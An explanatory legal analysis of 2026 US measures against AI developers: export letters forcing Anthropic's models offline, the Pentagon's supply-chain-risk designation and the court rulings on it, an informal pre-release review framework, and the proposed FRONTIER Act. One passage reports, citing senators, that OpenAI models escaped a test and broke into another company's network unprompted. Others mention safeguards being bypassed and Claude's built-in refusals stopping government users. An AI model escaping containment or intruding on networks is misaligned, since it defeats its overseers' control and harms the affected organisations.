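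The Berman Amendment prevents presidents from using the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main statute behind US sanctions, to block trade in "informational materials" such as books, films and news. In 2020 a federal judge relied partly on the amendment when he stopped the first Trump administration from banning downloads of TikTok. A model's answers are arguably informational too, but Commerce acted under ECRA, which has no equivalent limit, so this argument probably wouldn't have defeated the June letter. The amendment would be a greater obstacle if a president tried again under the sanctions statute. Sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, so that statute handles hosted access more naturally than the EAR do.

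Commerce therefore had a good case for controlling who could handle the weights, including Anthropic's foreign staff, but a weak one for controlling ordinary use. The weak case might still have survived in court, because 50 U.S.C. § 4821 bars challenges to export control decisions under the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual way of arguing that an agency has acted arbitrarily. Challengers have to show that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, and judges are often reluctant to second-guess officials on national security.

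### The Legion lawsuit

Anthropic complied and negotiated, but one of its customers sued. Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes litigation software, had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. It filed its complaint in federal court in Washington on 23 June, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion argued, among other things, that the order went beyond what ECRA allows, and asked the judge to set it aside. It also signalled that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026).

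Legion dropped the case once Anthropic restored access. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, from Spencer Fane, which represented Legion, quotes one of the firm's lawyers as saying that other companies building on American AI still face the same threat. No judge ruled on the arguments about hosted models, so Commerce can use them again.

The controls could hurt a business in the 18 days they lasted, but a court usually needs longer than that to decide a hard question. Courts can sometimes rule on a dispute that has ended if it is likely to recur and to end each time before they can decide it, but someone has to keep the case going. A customer that has its service back has little reason to pay for more litigation, and a developer may not want to renew a dispute with its regulator.

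### What Congress was told

On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick 12 questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether other public models had the same abilities, whether other developers had received such letters, and who would decide when to restore access. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process in § 4817.

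Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House budget hearing in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and that none was required. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but they don't have to approve an is-informed letter. This seems correct for a letter under § 744.22, but it doesn't settle whether Commerce could also rely on § 4817, which has its own process.

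Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, asked about a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the matter with the White House. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler would neither confirm nor deny the report, but said that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". He said the technical assessment came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of Commerce. Anthropic says that researchers from the same centre tested the original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Both statements could be true, since strong safeguards can still have a worrying gap, but the centre's assessment isn't public.

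Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on 3 August (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026). They asked what notice a developer would get in future, whether it could present its own technical evidence, and how it could appeal. They accepted that officials might have had real security concerns, but complained that neither developers nor customers could predict when the government would act.

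### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress was already considering a bill that would settle part of the legal question. The Remote Access Security Act, H.R. 2683, would let Commerce require a licence when a foreign person uses a controlled item over a network, such as through a cloud service. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. Two Republican and two Democratic senators had introduced a companion bill, S. 3519, in December 2025.

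Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. The House bill's last recorded step was on 13 January, when it went to the Senate Banking Committee, which also has the companion bill. Both will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its current term ends on 3 January 2027.

Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both treat the House vote as a sign that existing law doesn't cover remote use, because Congress would otherwise have had no need for the bill. The vote is some evidence of this, but courts usually give little weight to a bill that only one chamber has passed, and members may simply have wanted to remove doubt about whether the law already covers remote use.

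Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026) describes the bill as covering remote access to "controlled items", so even if it passed, Commerce would still have to establish that a hosted model is one. The control list has had no entry for model weights since November. BIS could create a new one, and Mayer Brown suggests using 0Y521, a temporary category already in the regulations. A published entry would apply to every developer whose models met the technical description, and companies would at least know the threshold in advance.

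### What a licence requirement can't do

A company can always comply with a licence requirement by not exporting anything, so even if Commerce won every argument above, it couldn't use the EAR to make Anthropic train a model, remove a safeguard or give the Pentagon a copy of the weights. Compelling any of these would require something like the Defense Production Act, with the difficulties described earlier.

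Commerce also cannot use export law to forbid a purely American service. A developer that could identify its users could legally keep selling to citizens and green-card holders, and keep developing the model with staff in those groups. Being allowed to continue development may be of limited use, since so many researchers at the leading labs come from abroad. Rozenshtein warned that barring foreign staff from the weights could exclude some of the people needed to fix the safeguards.

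Officials can nevertheless get a company to take specific actions by offering to lift the restriction. While its best products were offline, Anthropic trained its new classifier and promised early access to later models, though the EAR gave Commerce no power to order either. Kessler told the House that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't submit models for the voluntary review set up in June.

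BIS could quickly send the same letter to OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. In June it wrote only to Anthropic, so customers could switch to another American developer or to Anthropic's older models, which the order didn't affect. If all five companies had to withdraw their best models, customers abroad would mostly be left with Chinese ones. The senators noted in their August letter that the share price of one Chinese lab roughly doubled after the June shutdown.

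## Exclusion from government business

Anthropic kept its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance past Hegseth's deadline of 27 February 2026. Hegseth then moved to exclude the company instead of using the Defense Production Act, and the Pentagon tried to stop a large part of American industry from dealing with Anthropic at all. In June 2026, the Commerce Department stopped Anthropic from serving foreigners.

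### When refusing to buy works like compulsion

Excluding a developer from government business puts pressure on it but does not compel it, because the developer can still lawfully refuse the government's demands. The Supreme Court held in *Perkins v. Lukens Steel Co.* (1940) that the government, like a private business, can generally decide whom it deals with and on what terms.

Unlike other customers, the government can also tell its suppliers whom to deal with. If the Pentagon stops using Claude, Anthropic loses one customer. If the Pentagon also forbids its contractors to use Claude in their military work, Anthropic loses some sales to them too, but the Pentagon is still only deciding what goes into the things it buys. A ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic goes much further. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the military and also rent Anthropic the computers it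 runs on. If they had obeyed such a ban strictly, Anthropic could have lost most of its servers.

Judges also give officials more freedom to react to what a contractor says when the officials are acting as a customer than when they are acting as a government. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin held that the measures against Anthropic were an exercise of sovereign power because they went far beyond ending a contract. She also thought officials wanted to make an example of the company. Such an example would obviously be aimed at other AI companies.

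### What the president and the Pentagon ordered

President Trump acted first, posting on Truth Social at 3:47 pm on 27 February that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology. Departments that depended on it would have six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help during the phase-out.

A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with the company, effective immediately.

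Agencies acted quickly, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The Treasury stopped using Anthropic's products, the federal personnel office blocked Claude, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to authorize it. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the consequences of dealing with it. The company estimated that the measures, if they remained in force, would cost it 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and similar clients, and several billion dollars in 2026.

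The legal paperwork came afterwards. On Monday 2 March, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating the contract, signed a four-page memo arguing that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Hegseth made the formal designation the next day. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### The two statutes

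Hegseth relied on two laws. Congress wrote 10 U.S.C. § 3252 in 2010 because it feared that foreign enemies would tamper with the military's computers through suppliers of parts and software. In 2018 it passed 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which gave similar powers to agencies in general. The two laws define a supply chain risk in similar terms, but the differences mattered in court.

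| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" it | sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| What the law protects | national security systems, such as those for intelligence, command and weapons | an agency's information technology more broadly |
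| Notice to the company | the statute doesn't require any in advance | before the decision, or as soon as practicable after an urgent one |
| Where the company can sue | an ordinary federal court | only the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days |

Under either statute, the secretary must find in writing that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available. Section 3252 also requires him to tell Congress which other measures he considered and why he rejected them. The Pentagon's regulations further require a risk assessment by its undersecretary for intelligence.

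A designation under § 3252 keeps a company out of national security systems, whether it sells to the Pentagon directly or through another contractor. It doesn't cover equipment that a contractor happens to use while doing the work. Section 4713 reaches further, but according to the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the actions it allows include barring an agency's contracts with a supplier and subcontracts that use the supplier to do work for that agency. A maker of fighter jets could therefore keep using Claude to design airliners. Neither statute seems to give Hegseth power over that use, or over what the Treasury buys.

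Only the D.C. Circuit can review an exclusion under § 4713, so Anthropic had to file two lawsuits. On 9 March, it challenged the § 4713 designation in Washington and everything else in San Francisco.

### The ruling in California

On 26 March Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction against the president's order, Hegseth's post and the § 3252 designation. She left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and to move to other suppliers by lawful means. The government appealed but didn't ask for an emergency stay.

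Judge Lin issued her final ruling on 27 August, and Anthropic won on nearly everything. The ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic was the easiest issue, because the government conceded that no statute authorized it. Its lawyers argued that Hegseth therefore couldn't have meant what he wrote. Lin answered that he had stated the order without qualification and never withdrawn it, and that the Pentagon could quietly enforce it by denying new contracts to companies that ignored it.

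Lin also held that Anthropic didn't fit § 3252's definition. She read the statute as covering covert acts and hacks, not a company openly insisting on a contract term. Michael had warned in a memo that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation, but Anthropic showed that it can't see, change or switch off a model once the military has installed it, and the government didn't dispute this. The government then argued instead that a future version might contain hidden faults. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon tests every new version and decides when to install it, and that the government admitted Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

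The Pentagon had also skipped some of the required steps. The risk assessment came from Michael instead of the undersecretary for intelligence, and Hegseth's letters to Congress didn't discuss less intrusive measures.

#### Retaliation under the First Amendment

The government may not punish a company for what it says about public affairs. To prove retaliation, a company has to show that the Constitution protects its speech, that officials seriously harmed it, and that the speech was one reason they did so. Officials can still win if they show they would have done the same thing anyway.

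Lin didn't believe the Pentagon's claim that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused its terms without saying so publicly. Anthropic's limits had been in force for two years, during which the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million. In her view, the publicity was what changed in early 2026. Hegseth attacked the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his post, and Michael's memo listed its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason for the designation. The measures also came one day after Amodei published his refusal.

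The judge also found that the government had violated the Fifth Amendment by giving Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand. She rejected Anthropic's argument that the president had no power at all to issue his order, because the company hadn't shown clearly enough which limit he had crossed. That rejection made little practical difference, since she decided on other grounds to permanently bar most of the agencies from carrying out the order.

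### The ruling in Washington

Anthropic did much worse in the other court. On 8 April three judges refused to suspend the § 4713 designation while they considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a summary of the case with its docket, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. (The United States was fighting Iran at the time.)

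The judges were visibly divided at the hearing on 19 May. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach" (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao worried that nobody can fully predict what a model will do, and Rao described Claude as "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Their worry is reasonable but applies equally to the models the Pentagon bought instead.

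On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Katsas wrote the opinion, which Rao joined, and Henderson dissented.

#### "Manipulate" and "deny"

Section 4713 covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product's design or operation to "deny" its use. The outcome of the case depended largely on whether those words imply bad intentions.

The majority gave "manipulate" and "deny" their plain dictionary meanings, which are quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article by a technology trade group that supported Anthropic. To manipulate is "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and to deny is "to decline to grant or allow". Neither definition requires malice or secrecy. On this reading, a developer manipulates a model by training it to refuse certain tasks, and denies its use when the model refuses an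 officer's request. Katsas wrote that the statute concerns what Anthropic does, not why.

The D.C. Circuit found enough evidence of such a risk. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, and these restrictions had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks. There had also been a dispute about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation overseas.

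Some of this evidence looks weaker in the California ruling. One episode involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The dispute over the operation began when an Anthropic executive asked another contractor a question. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

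Henderson interpreted "manipulate" and "deny" using the words around them, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and what members of Congress had said the law was for. She concluded that the law addresses "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She also objected that, on the majority's reading, a contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction the Pentagon finds unreasonable poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation.

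That objection seems strong. Many software suppliers limit what customers may do with their products, and the majority's definition could let the Pentagon treat an ordinary licence term it dislikes as a threat to national security. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) likewise criticizes the court for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described different threats. But the text gives the majority some support, because Congress wrote "any person" in § 4713 where it had written "an adversary" in § 3252, and it attached "maliciously" to only one of the verbs.

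#### The same dates, read differently

The D.C. Circuit majority also rejected the retaliation claim. It agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion seriously harmed the company, but it saw no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the reasoning. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract even though the company had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and it kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on AI weapons in January 2026. It excluded the company only when he finally refused the contract term. Henderson didn't rule on the claim because she had already found that the statute didn't authorize the exclusion.

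Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) had already raised a question about the retaliation claim in March, and the majority's chronology is a fair reason for doubt. Amodei's refusal was both a business decision and a public statement, so the timing alone can't show which one Hegseth was responding to. The breadth of the response is better evidence. Anthropic's refusal of a contract term explains why the Pentagon would drop it as a supplier, but not why the housing finance agency had to drop it too, or why a contractor should give up Claude in its civilian business.

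The D.C. Circuit didn't have to explain those wider measures, because it was reviewing only the § 4713 exclusion. Both rulings can stand for now, even though the courts disagree about Hegseth's motives. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. Under the California ruling, contractors may use Claude for all other work, and agencies can't enforce the president's order.

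On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would agree, because the full court had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government's appeal against the March injunction had been on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

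### What a military can ask of a supplier

The Pentagon's best argument is about reliability. If a unit plans around a model, its commander needs to know that the model will do any lawful task and that no contract dispute will arise partway through. Michael said in a court declaration that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had proposed that officials call the company in real time for permission to go beyond one of its limits. If that is accurate, officers would understandably object.

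Joel Thayer, a fellow at the America First Policy Institute, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Judge Lin gave too little weight to this uncertainty. He accepts that a company may "criticize the government and decline its business", but he objects to a supplier taking the business and keeping control over lawful uses. There is also a democratic argument, since voters can remove a president who misuses AI but have no say over Anthropic's board.

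Anthropic responds that it was refusing two uses, partly because it knew the product. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing laws weren't written to address, so a promise to obey the law wouldn't be enough. He repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier.

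Nobody in either case disputed that the Pentagon could stop using Claude. The harder question is whether it needed a special power to keep Claude out of other companies' products. The government said that ordinary purchasing rules wouldn't cover Anthropic as a subcontractor. Lin replied that contractors generally can't give subcontracts above $45,000 to a company the government has barred. But that rule has an exception for off-the-shelf commercial products, which might well include Claude, so the government may have been right. That would justify a ban on Claude in military work, but not the boycott, which the government's lawyers didn't try to defend on the merits.

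### The rivals that accepted

Hegseth told Amodei on 24 February that the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from". Several of them had already agreed to the terms that Anthropic was refusing, or soon did:

- xAI, now SpaceXAI, accepted use for any lawful purpose in classified systems in February, before the deadline. It announced no exceptions like Anthropic's.
- OpenAI announced a deal for classified work on the night of 27 February, hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties with Anthropic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the agreement ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. In early March the company added wording against the intentional surveillance of Americans.
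- Google reportedly signed a classified agreement in April for any lawful government purpose. The reported wording said that the system was not meant for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gave Google no veto over lawful operations.

OpenAI's limits sound much like Anthropic's, yet the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's and rejected Anthropic's. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI agreed to all lawful uses and then described limits that the Pentagon said the law and its own policies already imposed. Anthropic wanted prohibitions that would hold even if the law allowed the use. In a leaked memo to his staff, which the California ruling describes, Amodei called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He was writing about a competitor at a difficult time, and outsiders haven't seen the full contracts.

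Anthropic's refusal kept its model out of some uses, but probably didn't stop the Pentagon from getting another model for them. It did cause a delay, since officials gave themselves six months to replace Claude. The government also found it hard to do without Anthropic afterwards. By April the National Security Agency was reportedly using the company's new Mythos model, and Amodei was discussing further cooperation with the White House.

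The government's case for punishing Anthropic's refusal was also weaker because rivals were willing to do the work. If the military can get what it needs from OpenAI, it doesn't need to damage Anthropic to protect itself. But punishing Anthropic can still warn those rivals, whose own limits might later conflict with what the government wants.

### Support from competitors and their staff

Employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in court, signing in their personal capacities. They filed a brief in Washington on 13 March, two weeks after OpenAI's deal, and again in April. In California, 38 employees of major AI companies argued that the measures would "chill open deliberation" among the people who best understand how the technology could go wrong.

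Trade groups also supported Anthropic. TechNet, CCIA, the Software & Information Industry Association and the Information Technology Industry Council filed jointly in Washington. CCIA's members include Google and Meta. In California, associations of government contractors described cancelled contracts and frozen partnerships, and said their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. Their concern was at least partly self-interested, since any supplier with restrictive terms could be treated the same way.

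Microsoft filed a brief in its own name in California in March. It trains its own models, but it also sells access to Claude and has invested in Anthropic, so it was protecting its own business as well. Altman publicly criticized the designation, but the D.C. Circuit lists no brief from OpenAI, Google, Meta or SpaceXAI as companies. It lists only one outside brief supporting the Pentagon, from Thayer.

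## Voluntary agreements backed by legal threats

On 26 June 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public, because the government had asked it to. No law required OpenAI to agree, but two weeks earlier the Commerce Department had used an export letter to force Anthropic's best models offline, and it could have sent OpenAI the same letter.

A voluntary request can bind a company in practice when the official who makes it, or a colleague, can choose whether to hurt the company. Commerce has wide discretion over when to restrict a model, so a developer has to guess whether refusing a request will lead to a restriction. If the law said exactly when Commerce may act, the developer could check the conditions and refuse safely. Suppose a delayed launch would cost the developer $50 million and a forced withdrawal $1 billion. Accepting the delay is then cheaper on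 average if the developer thinks refusal carries more than a 5% chance of a forced withdrawal. The official doesn't need to mention withdrawal if the developer knows it has happened to another company.

### Where persuasion becomes coercion

Officials may ask companies for favours, argue with them and criticize them in public, but the Supreme Court set a limit on such pressure in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people, thanked them in advance for cooperating, and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. Police then visited the distributors to ask what they had done. One wholesaler stopped selling the listed books.

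The commission had no power to ban a book or prosecute anyone, and it claimed to be giving advice. The Court held that the commission was running an unconstitutional system of informal censorship, because people don't lightly ignore "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution.

In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) the Court applied the same principle to Maria Vullo, formerly New York's chief financial regulator. According to the National Rifle Association (NRA), she told executives at Lloyd's of London that she would be less interested in pursuing their insurance violations if they stopped insuring gun groups. All nine justices agreed that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. The test is whether someone could reasonably understand an official's conduct, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Judges commonly consider the official's tone and power over the company,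 whether the official mentioned consequences, and whether the company felt threatened.

Both cases concern pressure against speech, so they are of limited use to AI developers. A company could rely on them fairly directly if officials told it to remove a political view from its model's answers. But if officials asked it to delay a model that is good at hacking, the company would first have to persuade a judge that releasing the model is speech, or that the delay was punishment for something the company had said.

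A company that wins on this point may still get no money. In 2025 a federal appeals court held that Vullo was immune from the NRA's claim because the law had not been clear enough when she acted. Customers would find it even harder to win. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that social media users who blamed official pressure for the removal of their posts could not sue, because they hadn't adequately shown that the pressure, rather than the platforms' own policies, caused the removals.

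### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to create a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework.

The benchmark measures a model's cyber capabilities. The director of the NSA consults other officials and decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The order leaves the threshold to these officials, who can choose whether to share their assessments with developers.

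The framework was to let developers do three things:

1. Ask the government whether a model under development is covered.
2. Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners".
3. Work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30 days come before the trusted partners get the model, whereas some news reports described them as a wait before public release. It adds that the order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model to themselves. The order also doesn't define a trusted partner. A model could therefore stay with the government and a few chosen companies indefinitely. That is a fair reading of the text, although the phrase "early access"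 implies that wider access will follow. Companies had reportedly objected to an original plan for 90 days of government access.

The order expressly denies that its section on frontier models authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This stops officials from citing that section as authority for a licence. But the order also preserves every power that agencies already have, which includes export controls, and it creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. A developer couldn't sue officials for breaking the promise that the review is voluntary. (Voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act come with more formal safeguards.)

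The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats participation as truly voluntary and warns that major developers might decline to join, leaving gaps in coverage. It also warns companies that join to expect probing questions about their models' design and training data. Early government access was not new, since Anthropic and OpenAI had previously agreed to let the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, see major new models before and after release.

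### The unpublished framework

The administration met its 1 August deadline, according to an official cited in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Two days later, *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) described officials and companies working on secret safety measures while the companies pitched ideas to keep their federal contracts.

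The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, when Conner listed the questions it left open. Outsiders didn't know which models it covered, who could read it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute tests American models.

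Officials have a good reason to keep the benchmark secret. A published hacking test would let developers train their models to get a particular score, and it could show attackers which abilities worry the government most. That doesn't justify hiding the procedure, because a developer could know who makes the decision, how long it takes and how to object without learning any of the test questions.

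### What officials asked for in practice

#### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI said it had shown officials its plans and the model's abilities before the launch. "At their request, we are starting with a limited preview," it wrote, as quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Sam Altman called this "bad news" because the company had planned to open the model to everyone that day. He said OpenAI was working with the government to make it generally available as fast as possible. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

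These statements are good evidence that officials made a request and that OpenAI changed its plans because of it. Altman had no obvious reason to invent a request that made his own product launch worse. The statements don't show that anyone threatened the company. Officials were still writing the framework in June, so they can't have made the request under its procedures.

#### The partner lists

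OpenAI said it had told the government about its partners' participation, which isn't the same as asking for approval. On 17 July, CNBC reported that the administration was now dictating who got access to frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to two people familiar with the matter (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). Anthropic reportedly needed approval for the list of partners in Project Glasswing, which gives organisations access to its Mythos model for cybersecurity, and OpenAI needed it for the list in its similar programme, Daybreak. The White House replied that participation was voluntary.

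Two anonymous sources are modest evidence, but their account is plausible because Commerce had already controlled the partner list for Mythos 5 in late June. That control ended on 30 June, so if Anthropic still needed approval in mid-July, no publicly known order required it.

#### The October threat

Emil Michael of the Pentagon is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, a task force where he oversees relations with the labs and how they report incidents. In October, the day after the task force's first full meeting, an interviewer asked him whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep companies in line. According to Stan (2026), in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, he said they were, citing past limits on exporting encryption, and named Justice Department enforcement as another tool.

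Michael cited the June case as proof that the government would act. In his account, which differs from Anthropic's, the company refused to pull back a model after someone bypassed its safeguards, and the government placed the company under export controls within two hours. He said the administration would "act with urgency should there ever be a real issue".

That condition makes the threat milder than the headlines suggested, since few people would object to urgency in a real emergency. But Michael would help decide what counts as an emergency. In July, Jeffrey Kessler gave the House a more specific warning, about companies that skipped the voluntary review. Michael doesn't control export licences himself, but *Bantam Books* suggests this wouldn't necessarily excuse him, because the Rhode Island commission in that case couldn't prosecute anyone either.

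Cryptographers went through something similar. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned an engineers' association that publishing some encryption research could break export rules. In 1981 a panel that included an NSA lawyer recommended that researchers voluntarily show the agency their papers before publication. The agency could ask for changes but not require them, although the export rules remained in force.

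### Licensing or cooperation

Adam Conner, a vice president at the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, has argued in Lawfare and in an article for the center that this should be called licensing. He says the government now sets the standard a model must meet and decides who gets it early and when the public can have it. In his view, no single step amounts to a licensing system, but together they do. He accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and objects mainly to the secrecy and the lack of limits.

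The Center for American Progress also describes how a president could abuse such a system. He could make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee, or hold back one company's model while letting a rival in which his family had invested go ahead. There is no public evidence that either has happened, but because of the secrecy, outsiders might not find out if one did.

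The other reading is that companies and officials are dealing with risks that worry them both. Anthropic restricted its first Mythos model to selected partners in April, before the order. OpenAI published its own proposals on the day of the order, and one of its executives told Politico that the company would push for mandatory evaluations. In July, according to a letter from five senators published by Sen. Gillibrand's office, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into another company's network without being told to. A developer with models like that has its own reasons to want official help before a launch.

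Companies may also cooperate for less admirable reasons. Just Security argues that the leading developers gain from a scheme they design with the government, because it gives them official approval and puts smaller competitors at a disadvantage. One law firm was already advising companies to approach agencies early and position themselves as trusted partners. On this account, the government doesn't have to threaten the large developers, but the public still has little say over who gets the best models.

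The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on 5 December, is a clearer example of cooperation. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They say they told the US government first. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods, and said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public.

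There is no public sign that anyone ordered them to do this. They had their own good reasons, since they depend on the same internet as everybody else, and both brought forward their own move to newer encryption standards. The NSA was also able to warn the operators of sensitive networks three days before the news became public. Fear of the government may have played some part, but the companies had enough reason to act without it. They also gave up much less than OpenAI did in June, because reporting a flaw doesn't delay a product that customers are waiting for.

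The best evidence that the review is voluntary would be a developer that refused a request without consequences. The only publicly known refusal, Anthropic's in June, ended with the company's best models offline, though the two sides describe the refusal differently. "De facto licensing" therefore seems a fair description of the review's effect on Anthropic's and OpenAI's strongest models that summer. There is much less evidence about Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, because CNBC's report covered only Anthropic and OpenAI.

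The comparison with licensing is still inexact. A company that ignored a request would break no law, and the export letter that might follow would rest on a legal theory that no court has approved. On the other hand, an applicant for an ordinary licence can usually expect written criteria, a deadline, reasons and some way to appeal. In their letter, the senators asked officials which legal authority they rely on when they tell a developer, even informally, to change a model while raising the possibility of an export control, and how they record such demands. Without a record, neither Congress nor a court can easily check what the government asked for.

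### Bills that would replace informal requests

The senators wanted Congress to pass a public and durable framework. The most developed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in the House with four colleagues on 23 July.

The bill would cover any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same figure that President Biden used in 2023. Larger companies would have more duties, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). Every covered developer would have to publish a report on a new model's abilities and risks by the time it deploys the model. A developer with at least $1 billion in AI spending and over $50 million in revenue across three years would also have to publish a safety framework and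 pay for a yearly audit. The largest developers would have to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to assess them continuously. The bill wouldn't require developers to get a licence for each model.

The emergency power in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the provision most relevant to what happened in June. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The secretary could issue a provisional order lasting 45 days, then a final order lasting 90 days, and could renew the final order only by making a fresh finding. Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it.

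A developer could ask for a fast hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court in Washington. Congress would receive a copy of every order. A company that disobeyed could owe up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations would be crimes.

Commerce would probably have struggled to justify the Anthropic shutdown under this standard if, as Anthropic says, the model had found only minor, already known vulnerabilities. But one provisional order could have covered all 18 days of the shutdown, so even a fast hearing might have come too late to help. Unlike export law, the bill would also let the government use an emergency order to stop a company from developing a model or using it internally, even if all its staff were American.

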